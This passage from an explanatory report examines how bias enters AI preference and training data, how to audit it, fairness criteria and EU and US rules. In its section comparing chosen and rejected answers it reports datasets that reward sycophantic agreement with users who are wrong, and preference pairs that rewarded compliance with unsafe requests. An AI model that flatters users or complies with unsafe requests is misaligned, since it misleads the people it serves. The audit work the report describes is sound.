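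To find out how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four replies to each. One was a model's ordinary reply, and the researchers chose the other three to represent two opposite values and a balance between them. The values came from two scales used in research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression.

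In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. Nearly all of the 21 models the researchers tested in English gave secular, self-expressive replies, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a developer draws four replies from one model in the usual way, the set contains a traditional one 15% of the time on average. When the researchers instead asked the model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

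They then tested whether this matters for training. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o pick whichever reply better fitted a given value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original replies barely moved towards that value, even though 21 models had written those replies. Models fine-tuned on the more varied replies expressed the value better than models without the fine-tuning in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o stood in for the annotators, recruitment did not cause the failure with the original replies.

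Meta used the same method to build Community Alignment, a public preference dataset from the same five countries. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and explained 44% of their choices in writing. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures to compare Community Alignment with PRISM and with the data Anthropic published in 2022.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
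|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 (two countries) | 2,215 (five countries) |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Anthropic's annotators made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's views could have a large influence on the data. Community Alignment is much better, but it covers only five countries, and over a third of its annotators fall outside the balanced samples. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM for its Western skew and introduces another preference dataset covering several countries, with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

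### How merging hides disagreement

In the three-country example, 4,900 of the judgements for X come from country A, 1,000 from B and 200 from C, so 61% of the pooled judgements are for X. Weighting the countries by their share of users would reduce this to 49%. The pooled figure would also be 61% if each country had split 61 to 39, so it can't show whether people disagree within countries or between them.

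Keeping only the majority label loses even more information. If all the annotators had judged the same pair of answers and the developer kept only the winner, the training data would not show that 80% of country C's annotators chose Y. The label also changes what the reward model learns. The Bradley–Terry formula fits the full 61% result best when X scores about 0.45 above Y. With only the majority label, which treats the choice as unanimous, a larger gap always fits better, so the scores keep moving apart until some other part of the training stops them.

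When each prompt has only one annotator, as in PRISM and most of the InstructGPT data, nobody can see whether people disagree about it. Ten annotators per prompt are usually enough to reveal disagreement. If 61% of people favour one answer, ten people chosen at random will all agree less than 1% of the time. A developer who keeps the individual judgements, along with each annotator's country, can decide later whether the model should reflect the disagreement, which is no longer possible if only the majority label is kept.

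### Comparing models with opinion surveys

When a developer won't describe its annotators, outsiders can ask the finished model survey questions and see whose answers it resembles. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

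Their score takes account of how far apart the options are. It takes the smallest average number of steps that answers must move to turn one set into the other, divides that by the largest possible number of steps, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and people split evenly between the first two. A model that always picks the first option is half a step away on average, out of a possible three, so it scores 0.83. One that always picks the last scores 0.17.

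Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Models with only pretraining most resembled moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback most resembled liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. All the models were poor matches for people aged 65 and over, the widowed and the very religious. Almost none of OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT were over 65, but Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the labelers caused the pattern, because the data and labelers behind OpenAI's commercial models aren't public.

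Saying that a model "resembles liberals" can also mislead. Among ideological groups, the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored highest with liberals, at 0.72, but OpenAI's older davinci, which had no feedback training, had scored 0.77 with them. Feedback training had moved the model further from every group, though least from liberals. The main reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, while real liberals disagree with one another. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought it only a little closer to that group, and it still matched some groups better than others.

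Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using 2,556 questions and one Anthropic model. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They did not move closer to Russians' answers when the questions were in Russian. They did when the model was asked how a Russian would answer, but some of those answers reflected stereotypes. For example, when asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians choose that answer.

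These models are long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about today's models. The method is still useful for finding groups whose views a model misses, and for comparing two versions of the same model. Its human data are good, as the latest wave of the World Values Survey has over 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). But new waves come only every five to ten years, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes, so a gap between model and survey may partly reflect changes in opinion since the survey.

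A survey score is a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation, where it doesn't have to choose from four answers. A country's average also hides the views of its minorities. A perfect match with public opinion is not necessarily good, since it would include the public's prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on guns at the same time. Santurkar and colleagues therefore advise against using their score as a target.

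The comparison also can't show where a model's opinions came from. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of preference training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Christian and colleagues' reward models likewise kept some of the leanings of the language models they were built on. A developer who finds that a model answers more like young graduates than pensioners should therefore ask the base model the same questions before blaming the annotators.

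## How to find biased patterns in the data

Even a dataset with a good mix of authors and annotators can teach a model to link surgeons with men or to flatter its users. Five procedures can reveal such patterns. It makes sense to start with simple counts, which need only the data, and to finish by tracing a trained model's behaviour back to its training examples.

### Counting groups, roles and traits

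The simplest test counts how often words for a group occur near words for a role or trait, and compares that count with the one expected by chance. Suppose that, of a million sentences, 2,000 mention a nurse and 100,000 contain a word for a woman. If the two were unrelated, about 200 sentences would contain both. If 900 do, the pairing is 4.5 times as common as expected by chance.

Counts take little enough computation to run on a whole corpus, and they are good at finding plainly worded stereotypes. But they can't distinguish a sentence that expresses a stereotype from one that rejects it, and they can be a poor guide to what a model will do. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied about 2.1 million demonstrations for Olmo 3. Female words outnumbered male words by 7.7% overall, but most of the 15 occupations they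 examined appeared mainly with men.

At each stage of training, the researchers then asked the model for stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. After training on the demonstrations, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's. By the end of training, they were 3.14 times the base model's, which would turn an even split into 76% women. Anyone relying on the occupation counts would have predicted a shift towards men, and Gadhia and colleagues judged the overall surplus of female words too small to explain the shift towards women.

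### Label rates and error rates

For labelled data, the developer can compare how often each group receives a label and how often that label is wrong. A difference in label rates doesn't show bias by itself. If annotators mark 12% of comments in one dialect as toxic and 6% in another, the comments may differ in toxicity, or the annotators may be misreading a dialect they don't speak. To find out, the developer can have people who know both dialects recheck a sample of each, including comments the annotators marked as harmless. This catches misreadings, but not mistakes that the checkers share with the annotators.

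As with filters, accuracy needs checking for each group separately. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested a classifier on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity and for eight identities. It divided the comments into 16 cells, one for each combination of toxicity label and identity. Even after a correction meant to help the weakest cells, accuracy in the worst one was only 70.1%.

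It helps to check first what the labels mean. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset about safety, annotators marked the safer of two answers, which could still be dangerous. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from it, and the model classed 82.2% of the "chosen" answers as unsafe. In HH-RLHF, the data Anthropic published in 2022, it classed 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe, since "rejected" there can simply mean less helpful. Only 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of the HH-RLHF pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. The exact figures depend on how one model classifies safety, but reading "chosen" as "safe" would clearly be a serious mistake.

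### Swapping a name, dialect or group

A counterfactual swap changes only one detail of a text, such as a name, a dialect or a group term. The developer gives both versions to annotators, a filter or a reward model and compares the results. If a reward model gives the same cover letter a lower score under a Pakistani name, the quality of the writing can't be the reason. *SCOPE* (2026) offers 120,640 ready-made pairs of prompts that differ only in the social group they mention. They cover 1,536 group labels, including many for groups that would be very rare in ordinary data.

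Swapping one detail in a prompt can reveal patterns that counting misses. In a second experiment, Gadhia and colleagues gave the model the same job and education and changed only whether the worker was a man or a woman. The later stages of training made the stories about men 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than the base model's. Stories about women became 0.27 standard deviations more varied after training on demonstrations, but by the later stages the gain was no longer statistically significant. The model wrote more uniform stories about women than about men even when the prompts mentioned both equally often.

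However, a swap rarely changes only one thing. A name suggests age, class and religion as well as ethnicity, and a clumsy translation into a dialect may read as parody. Some differences are also correct, such as when medical advice depends on whether the patient could be pregnant. The test also covers only the details that the auditor thought to vary.

### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that a preference label shows which answer is better but not why. An auditor can look for unintended reasons by measuring a feature such as length, tone or flattery in both answers of every pair and checking whether the chosen answers have more of it.

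Length is the easiest feature to measure. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined data in which chosen answers averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a trivial difference. But an average can hide opposite preferences, for instance if annotators liked short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones. HelpSteer, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, has separate helpfulness and verbosity scores for its roughly 37,000 answers, according to *CleanRM* (2026), so an auditor can more easily check whether the two rise together.

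Tone shows a more consistent pattern. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that preferred answers were more positive and closer in meaning to the prompt in both PRISM and UltraFeedback. People chose the preferred answers in PRISM, while GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, so the pattern appeared with both human and model annotators. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but even a tiny difference can be significant in datasets this large.

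The most careful recent audit looks at agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, distinguishes sycophancy from justified agreement. A language model first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority verdict of three human raters on 275 of 299 test items. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

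| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The most worrying figure is for Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote between two models' answers. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement was for claims that deserved it. An auditor who saw only the top row would have judged HH-RLHF the worse of the two.

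Community Alignment looks least biased toward agreeable answers, but 70% of its pairs were ties, from which an auditor can learn little about what annotators prefer. Without the ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 52% of pairs, against 59% in each of the other datasets, so ties don't fully explain the difference. The gap was also smallest for Community Alignment when two other models did the grading. Meta built the dataset itself, so an outside replication would still be useful.

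These audits all start from a feature that someone already suspected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for features without choosing them beforehand. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into components, many of which match a recognisable concept. Across seven datasets, a few readable features accounted for most of the preference signal. The method also separates the preferences a dataset can measure, given the answers it contains, from those its annotators express.

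### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Influence methods start with something the trained model does and look for the training examples responsible. A common approach calculates how training on each example would shift the model's parameters, then ranks the examples by how much that shift would raise the probability of the behaviour. It can find examples that share no obvious words with the model's answer. The scores are approximations, though, and they take a lot of computation for a large model. They may also miss a slant spread thinly over a million documents, because no single document scores highly. The most reliable check is to retrain the model without the suspected examples and see whether the behaviour changes.

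In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted from the data what a model would learn, then trained one to check. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts that were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. They compared each group of similar pairs with the rest of the dataset, so that a general difference, such as longer chosen answers, would not look specific to one topic. They also split the data in half and kept only results that pointed the same way in both halves.

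For broad features of the answers, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how a Llama model changed during preference training. For features tied to a particular kind of prompt, they explained 58%, probably because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The audit also found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on a test of refusing such requests after training, as predicted. These confirmed predictions are much stronger evidence than a difference in the data alone, although they come from one model with 8 billion parameters and cover only the concepts the tool could detect.

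### Small groups

Every one of these comparisons becomes unreliable when a group is small. For a rate p based on n independent judgements, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a rate of 50%, 100 judgements give a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, and 1,000 give about ±3. Halving the margin takes four times as many judgements. A large sample from the majority group doesn't make up for a small sample from the minority group. With 1,000 judgements from the majority and 100 from the minority, the margin on the difference between their rates is still about ±10 points.

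The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, which is usually not true of preference data. In the three-country example, Country C's 1,000 judgements come from 50 people who made 20 each. If the correlation between two judgements by the same person is 0.2, the data carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 208, independent judgements. The margin of error on the 20% who chose X then grows from ±2.5 points to about ±5.4. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that shared working conditions can cause a similar loss by making different annotators' judgements more alike.

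Developers also need to check intersectional groups, such as older women or young Muslim men, because a bias against such a group may disappear when each characteristic is checked separately. Suppose a reward model approves 60% of texts by older women and younger men, but 40% of those by younger women and older men. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for women, men, older people and younger people alike. But checking intersectional groups makes small samples more of a problem. Splitting 1,000 judgements by two genders, four age bands and five ethnic groups leaves an average of 25 per group, which gives each group's approval rate a margin of error of about ±20 points.

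Bhattacharjee and colleagues left out any slice with 100 or fewer cases. That is reasonable in a published table, but a developer should list such groups as untested, because readers can easily mistake a missing figure for a finding of no bias. If a group matters to the model's purpose, the developer needs to collect more data from it.

### Many comparisons at once

An audit that tests 40 groups also produces false alarms. If none of the groups really differs and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the developer can expect two "significant" gaps. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%.

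The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false findings. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of (k / m) × q, where m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of false findings. The auditor then finds the last rank whose p-value is at or below its limit and accepts all results up to that rank. With 40 tests and q at 5%, the first three limits are 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375, so p-values of 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.003 would pass. If the next smallest were 0.02, it would exceed its limit of 0.005, although it would count as significant in a single test.

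Ravuru and Srivastava used this procedure on one part of their data and then required each pattern to appear again in another part. A developer can do the same by setting aside some of the data before the audit starts. The decision log should also record the number of tests, because the correction is impossible if someone tries 200 comparisons and reports only the three most striking ones.

### Why a gap does not show its cause

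A gap that remains after these checks is evidence of a problem, but it may have several causes. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ in their annotators, their prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the instructions. Any of these could explain why one rewards agreement with mistaken moral claims and the other doesn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools of annotators may help, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the pool from the effects of the other differences.

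To narrow down the causes of a biased pattern, a developer has to change one possible cause at a time. Giving the same pairs to new annotators tests whether the pattern depends on who the annotators are, and giving the same annotators new instructions tests whether it depends on the instructions. Comparing the data before and after a filter tests whether the filter contributes to the pattern. When a difference might only reflect what people write about, comparing texts on the same topic helps.

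Showing that a pattern in the data affects a model also requires a separate test. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a dataset in which models judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The odds of the label "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" was present. To test whether models relied on such patterns, the researchers had GPT-4o edit each one out while keeping the meaning, and measured how the models' predictions changed. Of the ten patterns they had found, the model BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data. On film reviews, the models relied on none of the patterns the researchers had found, and correcting for those patterns did not help. BERT and RoBERTa are old and small, so the counts may not hold for current models, but the editing test would also work on a reward model.

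Even when a gap's cause and effect are known, whether it is wrong depends on what the data are for and whom the pattern harms.

### When the test needs sensitive data

To compare groups, a developer has to know who belongs to each. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) gives the example of an agency that looks for fraud in student grants. Its system has no data on ethnicity, but it uses a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Together these may act as a proxy for ethnicity, so that the system singles out students from certain ethnic groups. To find out whether they do, the agency needs to know the students' ethnicity.

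The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. People can explicitly consent to the use of their data, but van Bekkum argues that organisations often can't get valid consent. A developer can at least ask its annotators, but those who need the work may not be able to agree freely.

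The EU AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. On 27 July 2026, the broader *Article 4a* replaced this exception. It allows these providers to use special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions.

| Condition | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try swaps on invented texts first |
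| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Replace names with code numbers, and keep the data out of other projects |
| Strict, documented control of access | Let only authorised people see the data, under a duty of confidentiality |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Run the test in-house |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Keep the totals, but not the individual records |
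| A written explanation of why the data were strictly necessary and other data would not do | Write it before the test, in the decision log |

Two of these conditions conflict with good auditing. Read literally, the ban on access for other parties prevents a developer from giving the data to an independent auditor. And once the developer has deleted the data, as required, nobody can repeat the test on the same records or reweight the judgements by ethnicity. A developer should therefore decide which comparisons it needs before collecting anything.

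### Beyond high-risk systems

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The bias must be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and all six conditions still apply. The extension matters for chatbots because most of them are not high-risk systems. However, the paragraph does not require companies to look for bias.

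The European Union argues for the extension on the grounds that systems outside the high-risk list can also produce harmful bias. The regulation gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and shuts some groups out of public services. The timing also lets providers of high-risk systems start testing before their duty to examine bias takes effect.

In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee the EU's privacy rules, supported the draft's extension in principle. They accepted that a biased system may harm more people than the testing puts at risk, and that no list of high-risk uses can be complete. But they feared abuse, and wanted to restore the phrase "strictly necessary", which the draft had weakened to "necessary". They also asked for concrete examples,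 a limit to cases where the possible harm is "sufficiently serious", and clarity on whether "may" implied a new duty.

The final law restored the strict necessity requirement, includes an example and makes clear that it creates no new duty. It sets no explicit threshold of seriousness, so "a negative impact on fundamental rights" could cover a great deal, and a company that wanted sensitive data for other reasons might try to use it as a pretext. The six conditions make that harder, provided that data protection authorities ask to see the written explanations. On balance the extension seems right, because without it a developer outside the high-risk list often could not check for ethnic or religious bias at all.

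### Guessing the missing attributes

Developers who can't ask people about themselves often infer their characteristics from a name, a postcode, a photograph or a writing style. For example, *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) acknowledges that annotators assigned the race labels in several widely used image datasets based on appearance. Such labels can show how a system treats people who look a certain way to others, but not how those people identify themselves.

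Inferred labels can also contain the stereotype an auditor is looking for. *DAIQ* (2025) studied how models guess a user's gender from questions that contain no clue to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, associated software engineers and business owners with men, and nurses and event planners with women. An auditor who used these guesses to study gender and occupation would mostly be measuring the model's stereotypes.

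Even classification errors unrelated to the outcome distort the result, usually by making a gap between groups look smaller. Gadhia and colleagues used a model to infer the gender of the main character in 9,600 stories for which they knew the answer. It was right for 90.5%, wrong for 5.5% and undecided for 4.0%. Errors at about that rate distort the result more when one group is small. Suppose 5% of a dataset's authors belong to a minority, and a filter removes 60% of their texts and 40% of everyone else's. A classifier that is right 90% of the time for both groups would correctly label 4.5% of all authors as minority and mislabel another 9.5% as minority. About two thirds of the authors labelled as minority would then belong to the majority, and the measured gap in removal rates would be about 6 percentage points instead of 20.

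A developer can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates for each group, but measuring those rates requires knowing some people's real attributes. Asking a small sample of volunteers is usually the best way to learn the attributes. The developer can then use the inferred labels for the rest of the data and report the error rates with the result.

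## When a biased pattern should be treated as a defect

An audit can show that a corpus associates managers with men, and that a model learns the association, but deciding whether the developer should do anything about it requires a criterion for what counts as a defect. People who argue about biased data often use different criteria without saying which.

Most of the arguments rely on one of five:

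- accuracy: the data misdescribe the world
- justice: the data describe the world correctly, but training on them would perpetuate a wrong
- fitness for purpose: the data don't suit the model's task
- representation: a view is missing or drowned out
- expected harm: using the data as they are would probably do more harm than changing them.

Three hypothetical cases show how much the result depends on the criterion used. In the first, a corpus contains business news that accurately reports who became a manager in a job market where employers turned down qualified women. In the second, members of a minority use a slur for their own group as a friendly greeting. In the third, one annotator in ten thinks eating meat is wrong and prefers replies that reflect this.

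| Criterion | Business news | Slur within the group | View on meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No defect in the reports | No defect, unless someone labels the greetings as hostile | No defect if about a tenth of the target population agrees |
| Justice | Defect if the model influences hiring | Deleting the greetings could wrong the group | Depends on whether the view is right |
| Fitness for purpose | Good for a history of work, bad for ranking applicants | Essential for a moderation tool, unsuitable for a children's tutor | Relevant to moral advice, irrelevant to writing code |
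| Representation | Rejected women's accounts may be missing | Defect if a filter leaves only hostile uses | Defect if majority labels erase the view |
| Expected harm | High in recruitment, low in answering questions about the past | The model may insult people, or a moderation tool may silence them | Small for most uses |

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to defend, because people on both sides of a political argument usually accept it. But it covers less than it seems to. The business news is accurate about who became a manager but contains little evidence about who would have been good at the job. A model that judges who would be a good manager from who became one will be wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. A developer can check how many people hold the view on meat, but there is no agreed way to check whether that view is correct.

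The justice criterion identifies the problem with the business news only because most people already agree that employers shouldn't reject women for being women. People don't agree in the same way about meat, so a developer who strengthens or removes that view in the name of justice is taking a side.

Fitness for purpose is a good test for a narrow tool but a poor one for a pretraining corpus, which has to serve uses nobody has thought of yet. Representation is a better test for opinions than for facts. If a tenth of the population believes that a useless medicine works, a model that gives medical advice shouldn't endorse it a tenth of the time.

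Calculating expected harm can settle these conflicts only if someone first judges how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a moderation tool meets 1,000 posts containing the slur in a general forum, half of them hostile, and 1,000 in the group's own forum, a fifth of them hostile. Blocking every post would stop 700 attacks and delete 1,300 friendly messages. That reduces harm overall only if an attack that gets through is at least about 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful deletion. Members of the group and the company's advertisers may give the developer different answers about that ratio.

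### What unequal records are evidence of

People who disagree about whether a biased pattern in business news is a defect often disagree about something nobody can observe. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes decisions using three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, such as how well an applicant knows the job. The observed space contains what the decision-maker can record, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as "hired" and "rejected". Under the paper's definition, a procedure is fair if people who are close together in the construct space are also close together in the decision space. Nobody can see the construct space, so anyone checking whether a procedure is fair has to assume something about it.

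They describe two possible assumptions, which they call worldviews. "What you see is what you get" means that the records reflect people's real qualities, apart from a small error. If d is the distance between two people's real qualities and d̂ is the distance between their records, then |d − d̂| ≤ ε for every pair of people, for some small ε. "We're all equal" means that every group has nearly the same distribution of real qualities, so a large gap between groups in the records must come from how the records were produced.

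Each worldview justifies a different procedure. Under "what you see is what you get", treating people with similar records similarly produces fair decisions. Under "we're all equal", giving every group similar outcomes avoids discrimination. Equal outcomes disadvantage the better-qualified group if the groups really differ, while following the records carries old discrimination forward if they don't. A developer can't tell from the records which worldview is right. Arrests may overstate one group's reoffending, for instance, but *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that the real rate is typically unmeasurable.

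The second worldview also has a moral version, which holds that groups may differ, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, so decisions should treat them as equal. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer's idea that people disagree about when in someone's life to level the playing field. A recruiter who needs a productive employee next week and one who wants to train a beginner can reasonably make different assumptions about the same records. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that this disagreement underlies many disputes about whether to measure fairness for individuals or for groups. If so, a team should discuss whether its records are misleading before it chooses a metric.

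A blocklist applies "what you see is what you get" in its crudest form, because it treats the presence of a word as a measure of hostility. Neither worldview helps much with the view on meat. Preference data are supposed to record differences of opinion between groups, which "we're all equal" would rule out. Under "what you see is what you get", the question is whether the ratings are genuine preferences, but the model may have reason not to follow even a genuine preference.

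### Measures that preserve bias

The measures developers use to test for fairness contain similar assumptions. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a measure bias-preserving if a model that reproduced every label in its data would always pass it, and bias-transforming if such a model could fail.

Suppose an employer hired 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants. A model that repeats all 200 decisions has an error rate of zero for both men and women, so it passes "equalised odds", which compares error rates. It fails "demographic parity", which compares the shares hired. If the managers were prejudiced, only the second test gives any sign of it. Likewise, a reward model that always agrees with its annotators will pass any bias-preserving test, whatever the annotators believe.

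When the pandemic prevented exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that fitted students' grades to their schools' past results. Strong students at schools with poor results got lower grades than they deserved, and this affected poorer and ethnic minority students most. As Wachter and colleagues point out, the algorithm had worked as designed. Someone who checked only whether it matched the historical pattern would have approved it.

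Bias-transforming measures make people decide explicitly which biases a system should have, but they don't show which outcome is right either. Wachter and colleagues recommend these measures for decisions about individuals in the EU because they interpret EU non-discrimination law as aiming to change unequal conditions, not merely to apply the same rule to everyone. They accept that a reader who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality can reject their argument.

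### Why no statistic settles the matter

One might still hope to find a filter that is fair by every reasonable measure. In general this is impossible, for a reason that emerged from an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have received a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because four quantities are tied together:

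FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a filter that looks for hostile posts, the symbols mean:

- p, the base rate: the share of all posts that are hostile
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged posts that are hostile
- FNR, the false-negative rate: the share of hostile posts that the filter misses
- FPR, the false-positive rate: the share of friendly posts that the filter flags.

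The two forums from the earlier example have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the filter has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | General forum | Group's own forum |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with the slur | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hostile posts | 500 | 200 |
| Hostile posts flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All posts flagged, if 80% of them are hostile | 500 | 200 |
| Friendly posts flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
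| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A flag is equally reliable in both forums and the filter misses the same share of attacks, but a friendly post is four times as likely to be removed in the general forum as in the group's own. The developer could instead accept a false-positive rate of 0.20 in both forums and still miss 20% of attacks. The filter would then flag 160 hostile and 160 friendly posts in the group's own forum, so half its flags there would be wrong, compared with a fifth in the general forum. Alternatively, the developer could keep the PPV at 0.8 and lower the general forum's false-positive rate to 0.05, but the filter would then miss 80% of the attacks there. The PPV, false-positive rate and miss rate can all match across the two forums only if the base rates are equal, the filter never flags a friendly post, or it catches no hostile ones.

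In the data that Chouldechova studied, from a county in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Any tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups would therefore have had unequal error rates. That doesn't make those error rates acceptable. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Even the base rates are open to dispute. In the statistics she cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as law-abiding had probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch one group more often than another, the two figures for p are wrong by different amounts. The forum figures have the same weakness. If outsiders decide which posts are hostile and mistake greetings for insults, the base rate recorded for the group's forum will be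 too high.

### Who may decide

Developers decide by default whether a biased pattern is a defect. They know the data and can act quickly, but the people affected have no say. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, recount that Elon Musk announced he would "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon changed. The change apparently came from Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Developers can change training data just as freely, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

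Public input gives some of that power to other people. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could find no other attempt to open up this kind of training, and they object that this one included only US citizens.

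The later Global AI Dialogues consulted people in several countries about education, public services and culture. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that participants broadly agreed that accessibility in education was valuable, but Nigerians understood it as good output, while Japanese and German participants understood it as personalisation. A vote on "accessibility" would have hidden this difference. Voting is also a poor way to protect the view on meat, since a minority of one in ten loses every vote, and a process designed to find broad agreement will tend to leave the view out.

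Rights law can protect a minority from both the developer and the majority. In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Whoever is responsible can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Under British guidance that Wachter and colleagues quote, saving money is not by itself a legitimate aim, and there must be no workable alternative that avoids the discriminatory effect. An employer whose recruitment tool was trained on business news would have to meet these conditions if the tool put women at a disadvantage.

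But courts mostly act after a complaint, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that EU law has no clear general duty to prevent inequality in advance. It also gives little guidance on which moral views a chatbot should reflect. The law can rule out some decisions but leaves many to others.

### The US rules on "unbiased" AI

A government can also influence training data as a customer. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements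 into a model's output unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find them.

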